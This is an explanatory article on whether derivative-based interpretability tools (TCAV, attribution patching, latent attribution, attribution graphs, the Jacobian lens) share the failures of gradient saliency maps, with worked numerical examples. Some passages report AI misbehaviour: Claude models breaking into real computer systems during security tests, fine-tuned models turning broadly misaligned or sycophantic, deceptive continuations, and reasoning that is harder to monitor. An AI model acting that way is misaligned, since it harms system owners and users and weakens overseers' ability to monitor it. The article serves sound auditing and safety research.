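# Do derivative-based measures of model activations share the failures of gradient saliency maps?

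## What a gradient says about a neural network

A saliency map scores each part of a neural network's input, such as a pixel or a word, by how much the network's output depends on it. The simplest kind uses the gradient, the list of slopes of the output with respect to each input number. Researchers have used such maps to explain image classifiers since the early 2010s, and since 2017 have gathered evidence that the maps can mislead. Newer tools apply the same calculus inside the network, to the intermediate numbers it computes on the way to its output. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published one of these tools, the Jacobian lens, in July 2026 and proposes using it in safety audits. Whether the older objections apply to the newer tools depends first on what people can learn about a network from a slope.

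### Layers, activations and the residual stream

A neural network is a function that turns one list of numbers, such as the brightness of every pixel in a photograph, into another, such as a score for every label the photograph might deserve. It does this in stages called layers. A typical layer multiplies its input by a matrix of weights, adds a constant to each result and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. A common choice is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. Training sets the weights, which stay fixed afterwards. An activation is the vector of numbers that the network computes at one layer for a particular input, so it differs from one photograph to the next.

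Current language models are transformers, a design with one feature that matters a great deal here. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps one running vector for each token position. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, the vector that stands for that token in the model's vocabulary, and every layer adds its output to it:

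h(next layer) = h(this layer) + output of this layer

At any depth, the residual stream is the sum of the embedding and everything the earlier layers have added. Attention layers move information between positions, so a change to the activation at one token can affect the output at that token and at every later one. After the last layer, a fixed matrix called the unembedding turns the final vector into one score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then converts the logits into probabilities for the next token.

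A residual-stream vector has hundreds of coordinates in a small model and can have tens of thousands in a large one. Elhage and colleagues point out that the individual coordinates have no special status, because one could rotate the whole space, adjust the matrices that interact with it, and leave the model's behaviour unchanged. Unlike a pixel, which is a place in a picture that a person can look at, a single coordinate means nothing by itself. A list of slopes over the coordinates becomes readable only after a further step turns it into words or named features. That step, which pixel maps don't need, can introduce additional errors into the explanation.

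### Slopes, gradients and Jacobians

For a function of a single number, the derivative f'(x) is the slope of the curve at x, and it allows a prediction about nearby points:

f(x + d) ≈ f(x) + f'(x)d

This first-order approximation replaces the curve with the straight line that touches it at x. A function with several inputs has one slope for each input, and the gradient is the list of these slopes.

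Take f(x₁, x₂) = x₁² + 3x₂ at the point (2, 1), where f equals 7. The slope with respect to x₁ is 2x₁, which is 4 at this point, and the slope with respect to x₂ is 3, so the gradient is (4, 3). If x₁ rises by 0.1, the linear approximation predicts 7 + 0.4 = 7.4, and the true value is 7.41. If x₁ is instead removed by setting it to 0, the approximation predicts 7 − 8 = −1, but the true value is 3. The gradient is correct in both cases, but the second change is too large for the linear approximation to be accurate.

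A function with several outputs has one gradient for each output, and stacking them as rows gives a matrix called the Jacobian. Add a second output to the example, g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂, which equals 2 at the same point and has the gradient (1, 2). The Jacobian is then

| | slope in x₁ | slope in x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| f | 4 | 3 |
| g | 1 | 2 |

Multiplying this matrix by a small change in the inputs predicts the change in both outputs. For the change (0.1, −0.1), the product is (0.1, −0.1), so the predicted values are 7.1 for f and 1.9 for g. The true values are 7.11 and 1.89.

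By the chain rule, the Jacobian of a stack of layers is the product of the layers' own Jacobians. An algorithm called backpropagation multiplies them together, starting from the output. It passes through every intermediate layer on its way back to the input, so gradients with respect to activations take no more computation than gradients with respect to pixels. One backward pass yields the gradient of one output number, so a full Jacobian between two residual-stream vectors takes thousands of passes in a large model. This requires a lot of computation but is feasible.

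### The plain saliency map and gradient times input

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, applied gradient maps to deep image classifiers. They started from a linear model, in which the score for a class is S(I) = w·I + b, where I is the image as a list of pixel values. In such a model, they reasoned, the size of a pixel's weight defines its importance. A deep network is not linear, but near a given image I₀ its score has a first-order linear approximation, in which w is the gradient of S at I₀. The saliency map is the absolute value of that gradient at each pixel. For colour images, they took the largest absolute value among a pixel's colour channels.

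Simonyan and colleagues expected the pixels with the steepest slopes to lie on the object, and they tested this in the localisation task of a 2013 image-recognition competition. Their network was trained only on image labels. They sampled the object's colours from the most salient 5 percent of pixels and the background's from the least salient 30 percent, then used a standard segmentation algorithm to classify the rest. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 percent of the test images, against 29.9 percent for the winning entry, which was trained on object locations. This respectable result is evidence that steep slopes tend to fall on objects, but it is weaker evidence about why the network chose its label. The segmentation step also contributed to the result. Simonyan and colleagues added it because a map may pick out only the most distinctive part of an object.

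The absolute value has a cost. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, left the plain map out of their comparison because it cannot separate evidence for a class from evidence against it. A popular variant, gradient times input, keeps the sign and multiplies each slope by the value of the feature:

score of feature i = xᵢ · ∂S/∂xᵢ

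Researchers first multiplied the gradient by the input to get sharper saliency maps. The tutorial *Robust Explainability* (2021) describes the multiplication as a filter that does not depend on the model and may reduce noise. A sceptic would worry about this, because multiplying almost any map by the image will make it look more like the image. Ancona and colleagues concede that nobody knows how much of the sharpness comes from the image itself, but they give a better reason for multiplying, which concerns what the score is meant to measure.

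The formulas need a small change for text, because words are discrete and can't be varied continuously. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (Bastings and Filippova, 2020) instead takes the gradient with respect to the word's embedding vector. The length of that gradient measures how sensitive the output is to small changes in the embedding, and its dot product with the embedding gives the gradient-times-input score. The residual stream begins with this embedding, and the same dot product can score any later activation, using the gradient with respect to that activation. Rotating the residual stream changes the derivatives with respect to individual coordinates but leaves the score unchanged.

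### Sensitivity, attribution and readout

People who ask what matters in a network may be asking about sensitivity, attribution, or readout. *Sensitivity* is how much the output would change if a feature increased slightly. *Attribution* is how much of the current output is due to the feature. *Readout* is what information an activation contains. A gradient measures sensitivity directly. Inferring attribution or readout from it requires further assumptions, and many disputes about gradient methods are about those assumptions.

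Ancona and colleagues separate sensitivity from attribution with a model of two investments, whose total value after ten years is

C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂

An investor with a spare dollar should put it into x₂, where the slope is almost ten times as steep. Suppose the investor started with $100,000 in x₁ and $1,000 in x₂. The final capital is $115,000, with $105,000 from x₁ and $10,000 from x₂. Ranking the features by slope therefore gives the opposite order from ranking them by contribution, and both rankings are correct. The better reason for multiplying by the input is that, in a linear model, slope times value is exactly what each feature contributed. The linear argument for the plain map therefore has a gap, because a pixel with a large weight and a value of zero adds nothing to the score. Bastings and Filippova reserve the word "saliency" for the contribution of a word and call the bare gradient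 a measure of sensitivity, so by their usage the original saliency map measures sensitivity rather than saliency.

When a function is nonlinear, gradient times input only estimates how much each input contributes to the output. In the earlier example, x₁² + 3x₂ at (2, 1), it assigns 8 to x₁ and 3 to x₂, which add up to 11, while the output is 7. Setting x₁ to zero would lower the output by only 4. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) reserves the term "attribution method" for techniques that require completeness, meaning that the scores should roughly add up to the output. Integrated gradients, which averages the gradients along a path from a reference input to the actual one, satisfies completeness by design.

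Ancona and colleagues proposed a stronger requirement than completeness, that the scores for any group of features should add up to the change in output when that group is removed. They proved that none of the methods they compared can satisfy this for groups of every size unless the model behaves linearly on the task. Integrated gradients fails, and so does deleting one feature at a time, because a single number per feature cannot represent how features interact. In their experiments, the methods agreed on a very shallow network that classified film reviews, but on Inception V3, a much deeper image classifier, the gradient-based scores often had the wrong sign. An attribution from a gradient is therefore more trustworthy when the computation between the feature and the output is closer to linear. Activation-space measures may have an advantage at late layers, because there are fewer nonlinear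 steps between a late layer and the output than between the pixels and the output, but most of that advantage is gone at early layers.

The gradient is an even less reliable guide to what can be read out of the activations. If one direction in the residual stream stores the number of characters in the current line and no later layer uses it, the slope of the output along that direction is zero, and so is the attribution. A simple classifier trained on the activations could still recover the number perfectly. A steep slope also doesn't show that a quantity is present, because the slope of the investment model with respect to x₂ is 10 even when x₂ is zero.

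Interpretability researchers call many of their readout tools lenses. In *the logit lens zoo*, a LessWrong post, mischief (2026) loosely defines a lens as anything that turns activations into somewhat human-interpretable and "maybe causally relevant" output, usually a distribution over tokens. Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) introduced the Jacobian lens, which builds such a readout from derivatives, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes the lens as replacing all the later layers with a first-order approximation. The lens lists the words toward which an activation would push the output, and Gurnee and colleagues use the list to read which concepts the activation carries. That inference may well be justified, but calculus alone does not justify it. An activation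 that makes the word "panic" more likely need not represent panic, and only experiments can show how often it does.

### The charges against saliency maps

Critics have three main objections to gradient saliency maps. The first is saturation. When a feature has already pushed the output as far as it will go, the slope is zero and the map assigns the feature no importance. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) illustrates this with a function that rises from 0 to 1 and then stays flat. The second objection is that some maps, notably those of a variant called Guided Backpropagation, barely change when random weights replace the learned ones, although Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, attribute this partly to the images in the test. The third is that someone can manipulate the map while leaving the network's behaviour almost unchanged.

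For image classifiers, these problems mostly affect debugging. They matter more for language models, because developers increasingly want to look inside a model for things its text leaves out. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026), Lindsey explains that Anthropic's interpretability team has turned toward present-day safety work, partly out of concern that reading a model's outputs and written reasoning will catch fewer problems as models improve. He reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. Gurnee and colleagues present the Jacobian lens as a natural tool for auditing models under these conditions.

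Investigators already use evidence from inside models in serious cases, but so far they give it limited weight. Anthropic examined four incidents in which Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests. Its main interpretability tools were natural language autoencoders, which produce written descriptions of activations, and the T-lens, which compares an activation with the average activation that precedes a given word. The T-lens requires no derivative, so auditors who distrust derivatives have an alternative. Anthropic said it trusted both tools less than the models' written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions, largely because researchers have more practice interpreting the latter.

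Noisy gradients have also caused problems for measures computed inside a model. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (*Circuits Updates*, October 2026) reported that some token positions contribute gradients noisy enough to corrupt the average behind the Jacobian lens, and that a version that mostly discards the worst of them gives more reliable readouts.

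## Measures that take derivatives inside the model for one input at a time

Researchers were differentiating with respect to activations long before the Jacobian lens. Most of the earlier measures compute a separate gradient for each input, while the lens averages a Jacobian over many texts. The earlier measures differ in which output they differentiate and in what they multiply the gradient by. The multiplier largely determines whether a score measures sensitivity or attribution.

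### TCAV

*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduces Testing with Concept Activation Vectors (TCAV), a method meant to explain a model in terms of concepts instead of pixels, such as how much stripes matter when an image classifier recognises a zebra. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures, runs both through the network, and records the activations at one layer. A linear classifier then learns a flat boundary between the two sets of activations. The concept vector v has length 1 and is perpendicular to that boundary, pointing toward the striped side. For some concepts, 30 pictures from a search engine were enough.

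If a is the activation that an image produces at this layer, and S(a) is the class score that the rest of the network computes from it, the sensitivity of the class to the concept is

sensitivity = ∇S(a) · v

TCAV uses a directional derivative, the slope of the class score as the activation moves in the direction of a concept vector v. If the gradient is (3, −1) and v is (0.6, 0.8), the slope is 1.8 − 0.8 = 1. The TCAV score is the share of images in the class for which this slope is positive, so if 90 of 100 zebra photographs have a positive slope for stripes, the score is 0.9.

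Counting signs makes the score easy to read, but it discards the size of the slope. A concept that raises the zebra score very slightly in every photograph gets the maximum score of 1. *Making Corgis Important for Honeycomb Classification* (2021), a paper about attacks on TCAV, describes a version that averages the slopes instead.

A high score can also be meaningless, because any set of pictures yields some concept vector. If a layer feeds directly into the class score through a matrix of weights, the gradient there is the same for every image, so almost every direction, even a random one, scores exactly 0 or 1. Kim and colleagues guard against this by retraining the concept vector, typically 500 times, against different random pictures. They accept a concept only if its scores differ consistently from 0.5. In one layer of GoogLeNet, an image classifier, the concept "dotted" scored highly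 for zebras but failed this test.

They also ran an experiment in which they knew roughly what the network relied on. They trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with a caption printed in each picture, and varied how often the caption was wrong. Each network's accuracy on pictures without captions indicated how much it relied on the picture itself, and TCAV scores tracked this closely. All four networks relied mainly on the picture for cabs. For cucumbers, their reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the TCAV score for the picture. Fifty people who looked at gradient-based saliency maps for two of the networks identified the more important concept only 52 percent of the time, about as often as they would have by guessing. Part of TCAV's advantage is that it gives one number per concept for a whole class, while each person had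 to judge a handful of maps by eye.

TCAV multiplies the slope by a vector of fixed length, so the formula has no term for how striped the picture is. A photograph that shows only a zebra's face could have the same slope as one full of stripes. Like a plain saliency map, TCAV measures sensitivity, so an auditor who wants to know what caused a particular output needs a different method.

### Activation patching and its gradient estimate

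Activation patching changes an activation and reruns the rest of the model to find out what that activation contributed. It requires no derivatives. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists other names for the method, including causal tracing and interchange intervention.

Nanda, in *Attribution Patching*, explains activation patching with the sentence "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", which GPT-2 Small, an early language model, tends to complete with "Mary". If the second "John" is changed to "Mary", the model favours "John" instead. The researcher measures this preference as the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". She runs the model on the altered sentence, replaces one activation with its value from the original sentence, lets the later layers recompute, and records how much the logit difference changes. Repeating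 this for every layer and position shows where the model carries the information about the changed name. That information stays at the name's position through the early layers and moves to the last position around layers 7 and 8.

If a is the activation in the run being changed, a′ is its replacement from the other run, and m is the chosen number, then

effect of the patch = m(a′) − m(a)

Nanda copies activations from the original sentence into the altered one, which tests whether a single activation is enough to restore the right answer. In *AtP*, Kramár, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) copy in the opposite direction, which tests how much replacing the activation disturbs the right answer. The two experiments can disagree. If two components each carry the answer, replacing either one may have no effect, even though restoring either one would be enough.

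Patching every activation in a large model is hard because each patch requires its own forward pass, meaning one run of the model from input to output. Kramár and colleagues count 2.7 billion combinations of neuron and position for Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter model, on a prompt of 1,024 tokens.

Attribution patching replaces each rerun with the first-order approximation:

estimated effect = (a′ − a) · ∇m(a)

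The gradient comes from the run that the patch would change. Two forward passes give every a and a′, and one backward pass gives every gradient. Each estimate then takes only a multiplication and a sum. GPT-2 XL has 1,200 attention heads (the units that make up its attention layers), so patching each head at each position of a 100-token prompt takes 120,000 forward passes. A backward pass takes about as much compute as two forward passes, so the gradient version takes about as much as four. Nanda therefore estimates a 30,000-fold saving in compute, but concedes that the comparison is a little unfair, since a sensible researcher would patch large pieces first and subdivide only those that matter.

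A small example shows what the formula does. Suppose three components, A, B and C, each produce one number, and the rest of the model computes

m = 2A + B² + 10C

In the run to be changed, A, B and C have the values 1, 3 and 1, so m is 21. In the other run, they are 4, 2 and 1. The slopes in the first run are 2 for A, 2 × 3 = 6 for B and 10 for C.

| Component | Value in this run | Value in the other run | Slope | Estimated effect | True effect |
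|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 4 | 2 | 3 × 2 = 6 | 27 − 21 = 6 |
| B | 3 | 2 | 6 | −1 × 6 = −6 | 16 − 21 = −5 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 10 | 0 × 10 = 0 | 21 − 21 = 0 |

The estimate is exact for A, because m is linear in A, and slightly wrong for B, because the slope flattens as B falls. In real models the estimates are sometimes much further off. Zhang and Wang (2026) found in *When Attribution Patching Lies* that the main cause is nonlinearities in the layers after the patch. Component C has the steepest slope and contributes 10 of the 21 units, yet it scores zero because its value is the same in both runs. Attribution patching can only find the causes of a difference between two inputs. In the sentence about John and Mary, it cannot find what makes the model predict a name at all, because both versions call for one.

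When the replacement value is zero, attribution patching gives −a · ∇m(a). This is gradient times input with its sign reversed, because it estimates the change from removing the activation. Attribution patching also lets the researcher choose other replacement values. That choice matters a good deal in a language model, where an activation of all zeros may be unlike anything the later layers receive.

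Researchers usually repeat the calculation over many pairs of prompts. Kramár and colleagues take the absolute value of each estimate before averaging, so that a component that helps on one pair and hurts on another doesn't appear irrelevant. They then work down the ranking, checking the top components with real patches. Nanda recommends much the same approach. A false alarm takes one extra run to rule out, but a component that wrongly scores near zero may never be checked.

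The same approximation can score a connection between two components. Because every layer adds its output to the residual stream, the input to a late component is a sum with one term from each earlier component. A researcher can therefore consider changing only the term that A contributes to the input of B, leaving A's contribution to everything else alone. The estimated effect is

(A′ − A) · (gradient of m with respect to the input of B)

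Syed, Rager and Conmy (2023), in *Attribution Patching Outperforms Automated Circuit Discovery*, call this edge attribution patching. They score every connection, keep the highest-scoring ones, and treat those as the circuit for the task. On three tasks whose circuits earlier researchers had worked out largely by hand, this method matched the known circuits better overall than ACDC, a slower method that uses real patches, although ACDC did better on one task. This is surprising for an approximation, especially one whose scores agreed only weakly with the true effects of patching. It suggests that a rough ranking is enough to find a circuit, but the known circuits are an imperfect standard.

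The method can also fail because of the choice of m. Some researchers measure how far the patched model's output distribution has moved from the original one. That distance is zero before any patch and cannot be negative, so the original run is at a minimum, where the gradient is zero. Every component therefore gets a score of zero, whatever its effect on the output. Syed and colleagues avoided this by using task-specific measures, such as the difference between two logits.

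Safety researchers have begun to apply the formula to deception. *The Point of No Return* (2026) ranks attention heads by the estimated effect of replacing their activations in a deceptive continuation with those from an honest one. The calculation needs a replacement activation for every token of the deceptive sentence, so when the honest sentence was too short, the researchers added more honest sentences until the lengths matched. The paired tokens may play different roles in their sentences, which makes the result harder to interpret than when one name is swapped for another.

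### Latent attribution at OpenAI

A researcher who has found an important activation still has to work out what it represents. A sparse autoencoder helps by breaking the activation into a few directions, called latents, from a very large learned set. Many latents correspond to recognisable concepts. OpenAI had earlier used latents to study a model that became broadly misaligned after training on bad examples from a narrow domain. Its researchers compared the model before and after that training, selected the latents whose activity had changed most, and tested each one by steering, which means adding a multiple of the latent's direction to the activations while the model writes. This method requires two closely related models, and the latents that change most may not be the ones that cause the behaviour.

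Dupre la Tour and Mossing (2025), in *Debugging misaligned completions with sparse-autoencoder latent attribution*, used gradients to select latents from a single model. They begin with a prompt that sometimes leads to bad completions and sometimes to good ones, and take one of each. For the bad completion, they compute the loss L, which is low when the model finds the completion likely, and its gradient g with respect to the middle-layer activation a at each token of the prompt. For a latent with direction d, the score at that token is

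score = −(g · d) × ((a − ā) · d)

where ā is the average activation over a large set of prompts. The first factor is the slope of the loss along the latent's direction, and the second is how far the activation lies above its usual level in that direction. If the slope is −0.5 and the activation is 4 units above average, the score is 2, so resetting this component to its average should raise the loss by about 2 and make the bad completion less likely. They average the scores over the tokens of the prompt, subtract the scores for the good completion, and average the differences over many pairs. The subtraction removes latents that make both completions likely, such as those that track the topic. With an autoencoder of about two million latents, testing each one by a separate run would be far too expensive.

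For simplicity, the formula ignores the part of the autoencoder that determines which latents are active. It projects the whole activation onto the latent's direction. Two million directions cannot all be orthogonal in a space with at most tens of thousands of dimensions, so a latent that is inactive in the autoencoder can still get a sizeable score from another latent with a similar direction.

OpenAI tried the procedure on two models. The first had learned to give inaccurate health information and had become misaligned more generally, and the researchers scored its latents using 35 pairs of completions. The second sometimes validated a user's beliefs when it should not have, and for this one they used 148 pairs. In each case they took the 100 highest-scoring latents and steered with each one, suppressing it in the misaligned model and boosting it in a separate, well-behaved model. GPT-5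 graded the results. Many of these latents changed the behaviour. More of them did so than among the 100 latents whose activity differed most between the misaligned and well-behaved models, and the average change was larger.

The same latent ranked first in both cases. It is most active on heated political argument and favours words such as "outrage" and "screaming", so Dupre la Tour and Mossing named it the "provocative" feature. It was also the strongest steering latent in both experiments, increasing misalignment by 53 percent and undesirable validation by 40 percent. The researchers might well have missed that one latent drives two such different faults if they had tested only latents that sounded relevant.

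Steering confirmed that these latents can produce the behaviour, but it did not show that they produced the completions under study. Dupre la Tour and Mossing themselves distinguish gradients, which find latents that "could maximally cause" a completion, from attribution, which is meant to find latents that did cause it. A more direct check would reset each latent to its average on the original prompts and measure the change in loss, which is the quantity the formula approximates. Their comparison also omits a ranking by gradient alone, so it is unclear how much multiplying by activity improved the results.

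Anthropic appears to use a similar method. *White-Box Interpretability*, an outside summary of the company's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that Anthropic's researchers used gradient attributions to identify causally important latents. Latents also have an advantage over pixels, because the same latent recurs across prompts and researchers can average its scores to reduce noise, whereas a pixel in one photograph has no counterpart in the next.

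### Attribution graphs and frozen nonlinearities

Latent attribution ranks causes but does not trace how one leads to another. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) set out to map the whole chain for one prompt, from the input tokens through intermediate features (much the same as latents) to the output. They call the result an attribution graph. In the original model, the slope between two features depends on everything else that is active, which would make the graph's edges hard to interpret. They therefore rebuilt the computation so that each edge is linear.

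Three kinds of nonlinearity are the obstacle. Multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), which process each position separately between the attention layers, apply a nonlinear function to every neuron. Attention heads use a softmax to set how much they draw from each earlier position. Normalization steps divide the residual stream by a measure of its size.

Ameisen and colleagues replace the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder, a separately trained network whose sparse features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and later ones. They freeze the attention weights and normalization denominators at their values on the prompt, and add a correction term for the transcoder's errors on that prompt. The rebuilt model then reproduces the original activations and output exactly, and its only remaining nonlinearity is the threshold that each feature applies to its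 own input.

With all this in place, the edge from a source feature to a target feature is

edge = activation of the source × slope of the target's input with respect to the source

where the slope treats the frozen quantities as constants. The edges into a feature add up exactly to its input before the threshold. Gradient times input cannot promise this in an ordinary network.

Suppose a feature with activation s affects an attention head's output in two ways. The head reads the value 3s from the feature's position, and it gives that position a weight of s/4. The output is then 3s × s/4 = 0.75s², which is 3 when s = 2. The ordinary slope there is also 3, so slope times value is 6, twice the actual output. If the attention weight is frozen at 0.5, the output becomes 1.5s and slope times value is 3, which matches the actual output. But if s rises to 2.1, the true output is 3.31. The ordinary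 slope predicts 3.30, while the frozen slope predicts only 3.15. Freezing accounts exactly for the current output but predicts the effect of changing s less accurately.

*Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) found the same trade-off in whole models. Golden froze the normalization denominators, the attention weights and the nonlinear parts of the activation functions in several open models, then multiplied the resulting Jacobian by the input embeddings. The product matched the model's final vector with a relative error of about one in a million, while the ordinary Jacobian did not reproduce it. The match holds only for the input at which he computed the Jacobian, not for nearby ones. An exact reconstruction is therefore weak evidence that an explanation would still hold under an intervention.

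Ameisen and colleagues tested their graphs by intervening on the model's features. When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, the graph has one path for the approximate size of the sum and another for its last digit. Reversing the features for the final 6 changed the answer from 95 to 98, as if the model had kept the right size but added 9 to 9. Reversing the features for the 9 gave 91, where the same reasoning predicts 92, so the account is roughly right but incomplete. Across many prompts, the influence of one feature on another in the graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature. Predictions got much worse many layers downstream. In the case studies, the researchers held the attention weights fixed during the intervention, so those tests could not reveal errors caused by freezing attention.

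Freezing attention can also leave the interesting part of the computation out of the graph. Given a passage about visiting Aunt Sally that ends with the word "Aunt", Claude 3.5 Haiku continues with "Sally". The graph shows an edge from the earlier "Sally" to the output, but not why the model attended to that word. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph traces the answer "B" back to the letter B in the list of options, but doesn't show how the model recognised 1945 as the right year.

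*Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* (Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) recovers much of this missing part. Before the softmax, a head's attention score is a product of two residual streams, one at the attending position and one at the position it attends to. If each stream is a sum of features, the score splits into one term for each pair of features. For the Aunt Sally passage, the important pairs included features for names of aunts and uncles. When the researchers suppressed those features at "Sally", in the relevant heads only, the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunt names. To track which head carried each effect, however, they switched from transcoders to sparse autoencoders at every layer, so the edges that pass through MLPs are no longer linear. They also cannot yet automatically explain why a head did not attend to other positions,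 which matters because positions compete in the softmax.

Attribution graphs have two other gaps. The first is inactive features. An inactive feature has a value of zero, so all its outgoing edges are zero, even when its inactivity matters. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that lead it to say it can't answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. The graph for a confident answer omits these features by default. The second gap is the correction terms, which appear in the graph as causes with no explanation. On a request for malware disguised with scrambled capital letters, nearly every node on the disguised words was a correction term, and nobody could trace where the model's refusal came from. This is a problem for auditors, who are likely to care about unusual inputs.

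Even so, the graphs have spread beyond the research team that invented them. Anthropic's *Open-sourcing circuit tracing tools* (2025) made them available for popular open models, and Anthropic later experimented with them in its alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.6.

### How the four measures compare

Attribution patching, latent attribution and attribution graphs all take the form of gradient times input, with a feature's activation as the input, but they measure that activation from different baselines. An attribution graph measures it from zero, so a feature that is active at its usual level can get a large edge. Latent attribution measures it from the average, so the same feature gets a score of zero. Attribution patching uses the difference between two prompts, so the feature gets zero if both prompts activate it equally. Of the four measures, only TCAV doesn't multiply the gradient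 by the activation.

| Measure | Output it differentiates | With respect to | Slope multiplied by | Slope times value? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCAV | Score for one class | Activation at one layer | Concept vector of length 1 | No; it measures sensitivity |
| Attribution patching | Any chosen number, such as a difference between two logits | Activation of a component, or one term of a component's input | Activation from another run minus the current one | Yes, counting from the other run |
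| Latent attribution | Loss on a completion | Activation at a middle layer, along a latent's direction | Activation minus its average, along the same direction, with the sign reversed | Yes, counting from the average |
| Attribution graphs | Input to a later feature, or an output logit, with nonlinearities frozen | Activation of an earlier feature | Activation of that earlier feature | Yes, counting from zero |

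## The Jacobian lens and its use in auditing

Each of the four measures above explains a score that the researcher chose in advance. An auditor who does not yet know what to look for needs a more open-ended tool. The Jacobian lens turns any activation at a given layer into a ranked list of words, using a single matrix that researchers compute once for that layer. It corrects the logit lens, an older tool that uses no derivatives.

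### From the logit lens to an averaged Jacobian

The logit lens multiplies an intermediate residual-stream vector by the unembedding, as if the model had no layers left to run. This often gives sensible words in late layers, because each layer only adds to the residual stream and a late vector already resembles the final one. It tends to fail in earlier layers. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) explains that each layer may store a concept along whatever direction suits the next computation, and only the last layers have to line up with the unembedding.

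The tuned lens addresses this mismatch by training an affine map (a matrix multiplication plus a constant vector) for each layer to bring the readout as close as possible to the model's final output distribution. This training rewards a map for predicting the model's answer, whether or not the model has worked it out by that layer.

The Jacobian lens takes its correction from the model's own derivatives. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues start with the residual stream h(ℓ, t) at layer ℓ and position t. A small change there shifts the final residual stream at the same position and, through attention, at every later position t′. The Jacobian describes that shift, and they average it over texts, over positions t and over all t′ from t onward:

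J(ℓ) = average of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

The Jacobian lens is computed from 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each, drawn from data that resembles the model's pretraining data. Each text has 8,256 pairs of positions, but these require no extra backward passes because backpropagation can start from one coordinate of the final vector at all positions at once. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the model used in most of the experiments, the "final" vector is the one before the last layer, because including the last layer sometimes made the readouts noisier.

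A Jacobian from a single text mixes the model's general tendency to say a word with whatever that text happens to do with it. Gurnee and colleagues average in order to keep only the general tendency. The readout is then

lens(h) = softmax(W_U · norm(J(ℓ) · h))

where W_U is the unembedding and norm is the model's usual final normalization. Replacing J(ℓ) with the identity matrix gives the logit lens.

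Suppose the residual stream has two coordinates, and two texts give Jacobians with rows (0, 2), (1, 0) and rows (0, 4), (1, 2). The average Jacobian has rows (0, 3) and (1, 1). If the unembedding takes the score for "spider" from the first coordinate and the score for "web" from the second, the logit lens scores the activation (1, 2) as 1 for "spider" and 2 for "web". The Jacobian lens first multiplies the activation by this average, which gives (6, 3), so "spider" scores 6 and "web" scores 3.

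Gurnee and colleagues say, slightly loosely, that the lens captures an activation's average effect on the model's likelihood of producing each token. *REVEAL* (2026), a paper on the internal states of AI agents, points out that averaging residual-stream Jacobians is not the same as averaging the derivatives of the logits, because the normalization step between the residual stream and the logits has a derivative that varies with the text.

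### J-lens vectors

The product W_U J(ℓ) is a matrix with one row for each token. Each row is that token's J-lens vector, and its dot product with the activation is the token's score, up to normalization. In the example, the vectors are (0, 3) for "spider" and (1, 1) for "web". The formula in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) also includes the learned constants that the final normalization uses to rescale each coordinate.

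Like the scores in an attribution graph, this score is the slope times the value, measured from a baseline of zero. But the slope comes from a thousand other texts, so the score may not match either the sensitivity or the attribution on the prompt being studied.

A vocabulary has more tokens than the residual stream has dimensions, so there are many ways to write an activation as a sum of J-lens vectors. Gurnee and colleagues look for a sum that uses only a few vectors, usually no more than 25, with no negative coefficients. They call the set of all such sums the J-space. An activation's lens component is the part that the best such sum captures. This component typically accounts for less than a tenth of the variance of the activations.

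Researchers can also use the vectors to change what the model computes. They can steer with a J-lens vector, as OpenAI did with latents, or ablate it by removing the activation's component along it. A swap exchanges two concepts. If V is the matrix whose columns are the two J-lens vectors, then

c = V⁺h

h(new) = h + V(c(swapped) − c)

where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, which allows for any overlap between the two vectors. If the activation holds 5 units of "spider" and 1 of "ant", it holds 1 and 5 afterwards, and everything at right angles to the two vectors stays as it was. The later layers then run as normal on the altered activation. A derivative chose the directions, but the effect that the researchers measure is real and not a linear estimate.

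### Recovering known concepts

To compare the three lenses, Gurnee and colleagues assembled six sets of prompts in which the model has to work out a concept that appears neither in the prompt nor in the model's next word. The sets covered two-step factual questions, word associations, translation, arithmetic with several operations, planned rhymes and spelling errors. For each prompt, they chose one position in advance and checked how high the concept ranked at any layer.

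The Jacobian lens did best on all six sets. It beat the logit lens modestly on factual questions and associations and substantially on the other four. On one question whose answer was "red", it listed "color", then "Mars", then "red" from earlier to later layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but gave fragments such as "vah" and "valea" in the first 58 percent of the network. The tuned lens listed "red" from 38 percent of the way through, and the intermediate step was hard to see. The tuned lens came last overall and recovered almost nothing on associations and rhymes, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

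The ranking reverses when the task is to predict the model's next token. The tuned lens is then the best of the three, and the Jacobian lens is the worst through most of the network. Gurnee and colleagues count this in the Jacobian lens's favour, since a tool that only predicts the output adds little to reading the output.

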